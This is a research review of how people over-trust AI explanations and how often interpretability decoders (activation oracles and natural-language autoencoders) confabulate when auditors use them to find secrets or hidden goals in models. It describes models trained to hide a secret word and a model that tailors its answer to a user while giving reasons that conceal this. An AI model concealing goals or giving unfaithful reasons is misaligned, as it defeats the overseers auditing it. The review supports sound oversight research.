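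Experience seems to make people more cautious, but it doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. In the 2020 survey, people who used machine learning more read the charts more accurately. More experienced people also had less confidence in the explanations and the model, though the correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27). Kaur, Nori and colleagues describe a respondent with only two months' experience who worried about the spike in the age chart, and another with four years' experience who saw nothing wrong with manipulated charts. The researchers attribute the difference to whether each respondent understood what the tool was showing.

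The 2024 experiment found no overall link between experience and satisficing. People who had spent more time with explanation tools were somewhat less likely to choose a wrong answer that a chart made look obvious, but experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation in those choices.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compares experts with novices. Co-author Angelique Laju, summarizing what appears to be the same research, describes 23 people who completed the same task with an explanation tool. Curiosity drove the novices, while the experts worked efficiently and cautiously. Efficiency and caution could conflict, because an efficient auditor may stop checking as soon as an explanation fits what they expected.

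### From charts to sentences

These studies show that technical experts can place too much trust in charts and numbers. They can't show whether prose would cause more over-trust, because none of them also presented the same findings in sentences. Their randomized experiments compared one charting tool with another, accurate charts with manipulated ones, and ready-made explanations with a notebook.

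The results suggest that people could over-trust sentences either more or less than scores. Many respondents misunderstood what a score measured, which is less likely with a sentence such as "the model is hiding the word 'blue'". But confusion sometimes made people suspicious, as it did for the participant who gave up on SHAP, and an auditor reading a clear but false sentence gets no such warning. The sentence also supplies the kind of story that some survey respondents had to invent, and people may be more or less critical of a story they are given than of one they made up.

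If satisficing explains the 2024 results, the riskiest tools are those that let users get a plausible answer with little effort, whether that answer is a decoder's sentence or a single probe score. Auditors may satisfice less than the participants did, since their job is to find faults. The participants volunteered through mailing lists and social media in exchange for gift cards or lunch coupons, and spent about 44 minutes on the survey.

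No published field study appears to have followed practitioners as they use explanations written by language models. The evidence on these explanations comes mainly from experiments. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, participants read explanations of charts, written by the language model GPT-4o and placed directly beneath the charts.

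## Controlled experiments comparing text with scores, charts and no explanation

In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which of an AI's outputs are wrong. Experimenters can choose cases with known answers, set how often the AI is wrong and count how often people accept its errors. They can also give several groups the same advice and change only the explanation shown with it.

The AI's accuracy affects how to interpret the results. People who see a persuasive explanation tend to agree with the AI more often, which looks like an improvement when the AI is usually right.

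### Explanations against a bare score

The simplest alternative to an explanation is a number for how likely the AI is to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both, using the same 1994 census data as Kaur and colleagues. Each of 72 online workers predicted the income bracket of 40 people and, after each prediction, could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's. Some saw the AI's prediction before deciding whether to switch, and others did not. Half of the workers also saw the AI's confidence as a frequency, such as correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people.

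On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Workers who saw no confidence score switched to the AI about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80%, so they used the score to decide when to trust the AI. This held even for workers who couldn't see the AI's prediction.

However, their final answers were no more accurate. The researchers think this is probably because the AI and the workers struggled with the same cases. When a low score led workers to keep their own answer, that answer was no better than the AI's. An auditor could have the same problem, because a score can show that a finding is unreliable without providing a replacement.

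In a second experiment, nine more workers saw a bar chart of SHAP scores instead of a confidence score. They switched to the model's prediction about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, much like workers who had seen neither display. In theory, the chart should have helped them recognize low-confidence predictions, because no single input stands out in those cases. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the chart contained no prose.

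In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison that included written explanations. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two involved judging whether a review was positive, and the third used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes.

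| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Human accuracy in pilot studies | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Form of explanation | Highlighted text | Highlighted text | One or two sentences |
| Effect of explaining the AI's answer when it was wrong | People less accurate | People more accurate | People less accurate |

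One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and the remaining groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people.

The LSAT explanations most resemble decoder text. A researcher condensed a test-preparation book's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences, then wrote equally concise arguments for the other options in the same tone. When the AI chose a wrong option, readers therefore saw a fluent argument for it, much as an auditor does when a decoder confabulates.

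In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve their accuracy. For beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% with the score alone and 88% with the score and an explanation of the AI's answer.

Those averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and LSAT questions when the AI was wrong.

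An explanation can increase over-reliance without changing overall accuracy. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong about 8. If an explanation made readers accept 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers, they would get 0.8 fewer reviews right on average. Accepting about 2 points more of the right answers would offset that loss.

Whether a persuasive explanation improves decisions depends on the tool's accuracy. Suppose an explanation raises people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points, and rejecting a wrong answer counts as a correct decision. The share of correct decisions then rises by 6.8 points with an AI that is right 84% of the time, but falls by 1.8 points with the activation oracle that found the secret word in 41% of cases.

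This may be why some earlier experiments made explanations look more useful. In one by Lai and Tan, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations also made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that people with the AI's help reached only about 75% accuracy, less than the AI alone.

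On the LSAT questions, 63% of people in one group with written explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and score, but the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people about 5% more accurate than the score alone did. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and they learned after every answer whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and came to rely on it less. Auditors rarely get such feedback, and a made-up claim about an activation is seldom obvious.

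In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people who received AI advice were slightly more confident than people who worked alone, but explaining the advice had no detectable further effect on confidence. People's confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well, with a correlation of 0.48 within individuals.

### Text and images on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations written by a model, whereas the LSAT explanations came from people. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

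Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI suggested a finding such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The X-rays came in four sets of 20, in random order:

- In one set, the suggestion had no explanation.
- In another, it came with a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI's prediction.
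- In another, it came with a written explanation.
- In the remaining set, it came with both.

The same classifier made all the suggestions, although the researchers told participants that each set used a different AI. They selected the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were right. The text generator received the classifier's prediction before writing, so it gave reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones. It was trained on real radiology reports, so its wording reflected the varying certainty radiologists express.

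Averaged over all the X-rays, clinicians were about equally accurate with all four displays. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with the map, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. Text seems to have made clinicians more willing to agree with the AI in general. They agreed with it 67.3% of the time with text alone, and 63.8% of the time on average with the other displays.

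Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate, people who read the text were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanation misled clinicians into agreeing.

True details may therefore make a false conclusion more believable. The NLA passage about the carrot couplet also mixed true and false claims, and an auditor who confirms its remark about "rabbit" may trust the invented header too much.

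The clinicians liked the text best, as their average rankings show.

| | No explanation | Saliency map | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Seconds per X-ray | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |

Participants also judged the AI with saliency maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier. An auditor could make the same mistake by judging a tool's accuracy from how well it presents its findings.

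Clinicians spent almost seven seconds longer on each X-ray with a text explanation than with no explanation, but their decisions were no better. This doesn't suggest that they saved effort by accepting the text. Some of the extra time went into reading, though, so we can't tell from the timings how hard they thought about the AI's suggestion.

Combining text with a saliency map worked best when the explanations were good for correct advice and poor for wrong advice. In those cases, clinicians were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. When good explanations came with wrong advice, or poor ones with correct advice, the combination did 3.9 points worse than no explanation, a difference just short of significance. The Kayser result suggests that giving an auditor a list of active features beside a decoder's sentence would help mainly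 if the list looks wrong when the sentence is wrong.

The text could describe the location, size and severity of a finding, whereas a map only marked where to look. Kayser and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of the text format and the extra detail. Auditors face the same combination when they choose between a decoder and a probe.

### The same content in different forms

Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, kept the explanation content nearly constant. They asked 375 people to each rate the credibility of four online claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact on a scale from 1 to 100.

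A system gave every group except the control group the same figures: the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of those sources. One group read the figures in a short paragraph, another heard a computer voice read the same paragraph, and another saw them in two bar charts and a pie chart. Two more groups received the charts along with the text or the audio. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it fell in the right quarter of the scale, so random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

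| Display | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| No help | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and audio | 55.3% |
| Audio | 55.6% |

People made better use of the figures when they were presented in sentences, and charts alone were not significantly better than no help. The advantage over charts is less certain for written text than for audio, which had significantly better results than charts for the more credible claims.

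However, the experiment can't measure over-reliance, because the system was never wrong. Robbemond and colleagues built its output from the fact-checkers' verdicts, so anyone who copied it would have had a perfect score. People came to follow it, and their accuracy rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. If the system had been wrong, the display that communicated its verdict best might have misled the most people.

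The comparison was also slightly uneven because the paragraph began with a verdict in words, such as "credible", which the charts did not include. The paragraph also contained all the scores, so the experiment compared sentences that included numbers with charts of those numbers. A single probe score is easier to read than three charts, so sentences may not have the same advantage over a single score.

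Every group reported about the same level of trust in the system on a questionnaire, even though some groups followed it more closely than others.

Auditors' preferences are also a poor basis for choosing a display, because people may prefer the format that helps them less. Robbemond and colleagues describe an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues (2021) in which people preferred graphical explanations but identified the reading time of a news article more accurately with text. The clinicians in Kayser's study preferred text even though it made them worse at catching wrong advice.

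Text explanations can also be conversations, as when an auditor questions an activation oracle. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared an assistant that answered questions about an AI's decisions with a dashboard that displayed explanations. The assistant gave people a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it, but users of either tool over-relied on the AI. A version of the assistant powered by a language model increased the over-reliance. The researchers suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth caused the over-reliance.

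The best form of explanation may also depend on the reader. In *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity*, people played a geography-guessing game with an AI. How each form of explanation affected their joint performance varied with traits such as openness and experience. Average results from crowd workers may therefore poorly predict which form works best for a small team of auditors.

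### Longer answers and readers' confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared this confidence with that of people who read the model's answer and explanation but did not see the probability.

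Readers tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Their confidence also had a lower AUROC than the model's internal confidence, so it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had carried some information about its own reliability that its explanations failed to convey. (Rewording the explanations to match the internal confidence narrowed both gaps.)

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident that the answers were correct, even though the answers were no more accurate. This extends an earlier finding by Weisberg and colleagues that people find longer explanations more satisfying.

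This result supports the prediction that people will trust an NLA's long passages more than an oracle's one-word answers. The effect could be larger for auditors, who usually have less independent knowledge than the experiment's readers did. But auditors might also treat a long passage as many separate claims and doubt each one, which the experiment didn't test.

### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

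Research on AI advice long focused on wrong recommendations and, as Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues point out, neglected wrong explanations. An AI can give a correct recommendation with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested written explanations in a bird-identification task and treated each one as either right or wrong. In the X-ray study, radiologists could rate an explanation as partly right, which is closer to the case of decoder text, which mixes accurate and invented claims.

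Si and colleagues (2024) had people fact-check claims using either search results or a language model's verdict and reasons. Those who read the model's reasons worked faster and were about as accurate overall. But when the model was wrong, its explanation shared the mistake and led people to over-rely on the model. Search results, by contrast, contain evidence from outside the model.

Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prose more directly. They showed people news headlines with an AI's verdict, and compared wrong verdicts alone with wrong verdicts accompanied by a deceptive explanation. The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and doubt about true ones more than the wrong verdicts alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations.

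Readers found explanations less convincing when the conclusions didn't follow from the premises, which weakened the effect. Checking the logic may do little to expose a confabulation, because a false claim about an activation, such as "the text has a header", need not contain any faulty reasoning. The experiment also used explanations generated to deceive, and these may be more persuasive than a decoder's accidental errors.

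### Explanations that readers can check

Written explanations can also help people correct themselves. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with AI teammates over 24 matches. The teams chose from 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These systems answered between 30% and 80% of the questions correctly.

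On one type of question, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players correctly proposed nitrogen. One AI used the right method but made an arithmetic error and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other answered "nitrogen" with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. Anyone who chose the answer with the higher confidence would have been wrong, but readers could check the arithmetic in the explanations. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen.

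When the players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right worked little better than chance. Zhang and colleagues had checked that their scores matched the AI's accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues had corrected the scores on their review tasks to match it. This is partly why a bare number was useful in their experiments.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This is the best evidence here that prose can reduce errors even when the AI is often wrong. A cited clue gives readers something to check. A decoder could offer a similar check by pointing to the words in a prompt that support its claim.

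However, Gor and colleagues didn't randomly assign the explanations. Each AI wrote its own, so the systems that cited clues may have differed in other ways. Players also tended to trust explanations that included quotations or shared surface similarities with the question, although coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question were better signs that an answer was right. A decoder that quoted the prompt could therefore seem more credible without being more accurate.

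When one of the two AIs repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Skilled teams were especially prone to this. An auditor who already suspects that a model is hiding "blue" could be just as hard to persuade otherwise once one decoder has produced that word.

These players relied on AI rather well. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion, and they gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. These rates count changes to the team's original answer, so they aren't comparable with the over-reliance rates in other experiments. Errors fell from 28% to 18% over successive rounds. The players knew the subject, committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and competed for points, and any of these might have helped.

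The same matches also tested trust without explanations. On another type of question, an AI could answer before its human teammates, and a wrong answer hurt the team. Players could mute an AI in advance but couldn't see its answer first. They based this decision mainly on the AI's recent accuracy, and eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving their AIs unmuted. However, they made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been ideal. A visible track record therefore helped people decide which AI to trust, but only after the AI had made some mistakes. Auditors could build a similar record by testing a decoder on models with known secrets.

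### What changed besides the form

The experiments' findings about text seem to conflict, but other differences between the groups can explain this. Only some experiments gave the groups the same information, and most of those did not do so when comparing sentences with a single score.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What else changed | Implication for decoder text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score or SHAP chart, for incomes | The AI | The score gave reliability, the chart gave reasons | Reasons may not reveal when to doubt a finding |
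| Score with or without sentences, for LSAT questions | The AI's answers and scores | The sentences added an argument | A score beside the text may not prevent over-reliance |
| Text or saliency map, for X-rays | The classifier | The text contained more detail | Detailed text can increase agreement with errors |
| Text or charts, for online claims | Nearly all the information | The text added a verdict in words, and the system was always right | Sentences can communicate a correct finding well |
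| Short or long explanations | The accuracy of the answers | The amount of text | Length can raise confidence by itself |
| Wrong verdict with or without reasons, for headlines | The verdict | The reasons were deceptive | A false explanation can add to the harm of a false finding |

The comparison of text with charts came closest to holding information constant, and it favoured text. But it tested only how well people received a correct message. The experiments in which the AI made mistakes suggest that what makes text effective at communicating correct findings can also help it spread false ones. An auditor deciding whether to use a decoder therefore needs to know its error rate before considering the clarity of its explanations.

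None of these experiments showed one group a claim as a sentence and another group the same claim as a label and score, with the same errors in both. The LSAT task comes closest, because everyone saw the AI's answer and its score, and some people also read an argument for that answer. It therefore tested adding prose to a score. Replacing the score with prose could do more harm, because readers would lose their only signal of doubt. It could also do less harm, if readers treat a score as confirmation of the text beside it.

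*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's plausibility (how sensible it seems to a person) from its faithfulness (how closely it reflects what the model computed). Unlike an audit, the experiments mostly scored people on facts about the outside world, such as whether a patient had pneumonia. A clinician could compare the text with the X-ray, and a trivia player could redo the arithmetic. Auditors want to know whether a sentence is faithful to an activation that they can't read themselves. They can test the claim with another tool or by changing the model's input, but they can't catch a confabulation just by looking at the activation again.

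## How often free-text decoders are wrong, and whether their wording shows it

Auditors could catch more confabulations if decoders worded their likely-false claims more tentatively. Researchers have measured how often decoders are wrong and looked for signs that distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Oracles and NLAs need different measurements because an oracle's one-word answer is either right or wrong, while an NLA's passage usually mixes true and false claims.

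### Twenty secret words and four oracles

The most detailed figures for oracles come from Torrielli and colleagues, who used the secret-word game. They tested four oracles, two based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Google's Gemma models. For each of 20 words, they sent 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", to the model that had the secret word, then asked the oracle about the resulting activations using three phrasings of the question. That made 6,000 samples per oracle for each way of measuring confidence.

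Each oracle saw only the activations and the question. Without the activations, its input would have been the same for all 20 words, so it could have been right at most 5% of the time. When answering in free text, the four oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time, which is far above chance but less than half. The larger Qwen oracle did worse than the smaller one.

Accuracy varied widely between words around these averages. The most common answer from the smaller Qwen oracle was right 83% of the time for "moon" but only 12% for "rock". The smaller Gemma oracle never found "wave" or "song". Accuracy also depended on the layer. On the larger Qwen model, answers based on activations from the first 27 of its 64 layers were no better than chance.

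The share of answers that could mislead an auditor is lower than the error rate, because an auditor would see that many of the wrong answers were useless. At least 98% of the wrong answers contained none of the 20 words, and many were just "secret", "password", "yes" or blank.

### Five measures of confidence

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence:

- For the self-report, they asked how confident the oracle was on a scale from 0 to 100 and took the number it wrote.
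- For label scoring, they asked the same question but allowed only five replies, from "very low" to "very high". They then calculated how probable each reply was and used the probability of "very high".
- The answer probability is the probability that the oracle assigned to the word it gave, multiplied over the word's tokens.
- For the agreement rate, they sampled 20 answers to the same question and took the share that matched the most common one.
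- For forced choice, they calculated the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and rescaled these to add up to 1. The most probable word became the answer, and its rescaled probability the confidence.

If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the sampled answers and $a^*$ is the most common one, the agreement rate is

$$c = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the example of the two answers about the word "blue", both of which the oracle had rated at 100%, the correct answer had an agreement rate of 75% (15 of 20 samples) and the wrong one 10% (2 of 20).

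In the table, the confidence rows give the ECE followed by the AUROC. A good measure has a low ECE and a high AUROC.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in free text | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Correct with forced choice | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Self-report | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.40 | 0.78, 0.50 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Label scoring | 0.43, 0.81 | 0.07, 0.78 | 0.18, 0.64 | 0.09, 0.81 |
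| Answer probability | 0.26, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.84 | 0.04, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.91 |
| Agreement rate | 0.06, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.18, 0.72 | 0.13, 0.89 |
| Forced choice | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.08, 0.94 | 0.09, 0.92 | 0.13, 0.96 |

The oracles' self-reported confidence was not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The smaller Gemma oracle gave "100" almost every time, although only 22% of its answers were right. The larger Qwen oracle's self-reports were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

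Label scoring used the same question and did much better, even though "very high" was the most probable label nearly every time, because its margin over the other labels varied. The oracle's probabilities therefore contained information about its reliability that its written number left out. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar loss of information when chatbots explained their answers. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that oracles inherit from chat models a tendency to write high confidence whether or not they are right.

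The agreement rate was the most reliable measure for free text, but it depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are. At a low temperature, an oracle repeats the same answer even when it is wrong. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the smaller Gemma oracle's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.61. Five words with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature, and ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

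An auditor with more known answers could rescale any of these measures to match the oracle's accuracy. That would lower the ECE even for self-reports, but it wouldn't make right answers easier to tell from wrong ones, because rescaling doesn't change the AUROC.

### Why a list of candidates helps

Forced choice produced more correct answers than free text on every oracle, and more than twice as many on two of them. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition, in which all possible replies share the same total probability.

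In this invented example, an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 50% and "password" 20%, but neither is on the list of 20 words. "Blue" is on the list and gets 6%, and the other 19 listed words get 4% between them. In free text, the oracle's most likely answer is "secret". If only the listed words count, its most likely answer is "blue", with a confidence of 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%.

The results fit this explanation. When the free-text answer was wrong and named none of the 20 words, forced choice identified the right word 32% to 48% of the time. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, forced choice identified it about a quarter of the time. Its confidence was also informative, since at least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct on every oracle.

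However, an auditor looking for a hidden goal usually doesn't know what the possible goals are. If the real secret isn't on the list, forced choice still returns a listed word, and the rescaling can give that word a high confidence. Asking the oracle to suggest candidates may not help much, because in 44% to 64% of cases none of its 20 sampled answers contained the secret word.

Torrielli and colleagues describe auditing with neither a list nor any known answers as the hardest and most important case. An auditor in this position can still use agreement or answer probability to decide which answers to check first. Bauer and colleagues (2026) used agreement similarly, keeping only answers that an oracle repeated often enough.

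These results may not extend to every decoder or audit question. All four oracles were trained with the same recipe, and a secret word is much simpler than a goal. Two free-text descriptions of a goal can also mean the same thing without sharing a word, so someone would have to decide what counts as a match.

### Vague answers to open questions

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, asked released oracles about models working on problems in subjects such as geometry and logic. About half the answers were too vague to check. An answer like "the model is working through a calculation" is hard to prove wrong, and an auditor who already has a theory may read it as support for that theory.

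When pushed to be more specific, the oracles gave confidently worded answers that were made up. In one case, a model was calculating the number of ways to arrange plates around a table. The oracle correctly referred to arrangements but described them as arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same problem when they trained their NLA as an oracle that answers questions. When they asked about a response on ways to bypass electronic locks, the oracle's answer was about memorable brand names and included the claim that "C4YOURSELF is intentionally chosen by users to be 'sticky' in their minds". The wording does not distinguish this claim from a real finding, and the word "intentionally" makes it sound better informed.

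They think a question makes such errors harder to spot, because the oracle can base a plausible story on it. Simple rewordings of the question also changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%. Training the oracles on one narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

### Reading activations or guessing from context

A correct answer can also mislead an auditor about where it came from. Most of an oracle's training consists of predicting the words near an activation, so it may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. An oracle is also a capable language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge. In either case, the auditor may learn nothing about the inspected model that they couldn't have learned by reading the prompt.

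Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks in which the nearby text couldn't give the answer away. The oracles did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on all three:

- They asked what answer a model was about to give to an arithmetic problem. The oracle kept producing the same few numbers. It produced "10" and "12" whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.
- They asked whether a user's stated preference had influenced a model's answer. The model had changed its answer to suit the user but gave reasons that never mentioned the user, and the oracle couldn't reliably tell these cases from others.
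- They used problems with and without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations for identical words from both versions. Its verdict was the same in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

In the arithmetic task, an oracle that produces "12" for every problem could have a nearly perfect agreement rate, so high agreement doesn't show that its answers are correct. Before relying on agreement, an auditor should check whether the oracle gives the same answer for unrelated activations.

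Oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers changed the earlier reasoning, most of the oracles' correct answers only repeated keywords that came just before the activation.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same concern on two predecessors of today's oracles, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without further training. LIT trains the language model to answer questions about activations, much as oracle training does.

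Earlier researchers had evaluated both methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary model that could read the original text but not the activations.

| Average accuracy | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The input text alone was enough to answer these questions well, so a high score can't prove that a decoder reads anything else from the activations.

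Li and colleagues then invented people and fine-tuned a model on their biographies to teach it facts the decoder had never seen. At first, each person's details fitted their name, so a decoder could guess a country from a name that sounded typical of it. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original details better than those the inspected model had learned. With made-up names and made-up details, both methods scored zero on every question.

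The researchers also reversed the test by teaching the made-up biographies to the decoder instead of the inspected model. LIT then gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers. But the inspected model had never learned the facts, so the decoder can't have read them from that model's activations.

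These experiments used small models and activations from only the first 15 layers. The inspected model may retrieve a person's details in later layers, in which case the activations given to the decoder did not contain them.

The secret-word game, however, is evidence that oracles can do more than reconstruct the text. The word never appears in the text, yet the oracles found it much more often than one time in twenty. Jakkli and colleagues also found that an oracle could detect when researchers had altered a model's activations, even before the change was visible in the model's output. They think the limitations of current oracles can be fixed.

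The two sets of results are compatible. An oracle may pick out a familiar word such as "moon" but not a fact about people it has never encountered. A hidden goal could fall anywhere between the two in difficulty. Auditors can partly control for guessing by putting the same question to a model given only the text and to the oracle without activations. If the answer stays the same, it is not evidence about the inspected model's internal state.

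### True themes and false details

NLAs take no question that could cue a made-up story, but they still confabulate often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to pick out the NLA's claims about each text and judge whether they were true. The judge was generally reliable but made some mistakes.

| Type of claim | Example, from a text on Korean history | True |
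|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

More specific claims were less likely to be true. This could mislead readers, who may take a name or a quotation as a sign that the NLA decoded the activation accurately.

Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the NLA named a Korean chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, when the text was about Korean historical records but didn't mention that one. An auditor who can compare the claim with the text will catch this mistake, but the claim looks reasonable to an auditor who doesn't have the text.

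Repetition was a better sign of truth than precision was. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true. People tend to believe repeated statements anyway, which would partly help someone reading an NLA's passages. This tendency could still mislead them, because neighbouring activations are similar and may lead to the same mistake.

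Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried using the reconstructor to check whether claims were true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual passages were too noisy for an auditor to rely on this test to check a single claim.

During training, reconstruction improved and the writing got worse, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. An auditor therefore can't infer from a higher FVE or smoother prose that an NLA's claims are more accurate.

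Hedges such as "likely" in the NLA's passages may reflect uncertainty about what text comes next rather than about whether a claim is true. The NLA learned its style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, whose instructions encouraged words like "often" and "typically" when the upcoming text was uncertain. The invented "Foolish poetry!" header in the passage about the carrot couplet has no hedge.

All these figures concern claims about the input text, because those are the claims researchers can check. Auditors are usually more interested in what a model plans or believes, and the error rate for claims about plans and beliefs is unknown.

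### Why good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true

A false description can still let the reconstructor rebuild an activation. Suppose an activation contained only the day of the week, and the verbalizer always named the following day. The reconstructor could learn to go back one day and rebuild every activation perfectly, so the FVE would be 1 even though every description was false.

Researchers created a similar situation in a 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. NLA training normally begins with Claude's summaries of many texts. The researchers began training one NLA with these summaries and another with false statements they had told Claude to write in relation to each text. They then gave both NLAs the same reinforcement learning and had a language model judge the resulting claims.

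| | Normal summaries | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Both NLAs rebuilt the activations about equally well, even though more than 99% of the claims from one of them were false. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less accurate.

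The researchers suggest two reasons why the false descriptions worked. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else, and that word may be enough to rebuild much of the activation. The false statements also varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn which ones went with which activations.

Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the NLA dropped it early in reinforcement learning, because a sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information. The training objective doesn't discourage false statements that vary with the activation, since the reconstructor can use them.

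The experiment used one small model and less data than usual. Even its normal NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so these error rates don't carry over to larger models. But they do show that an auditor can't tell from the FVE whether a description is true.

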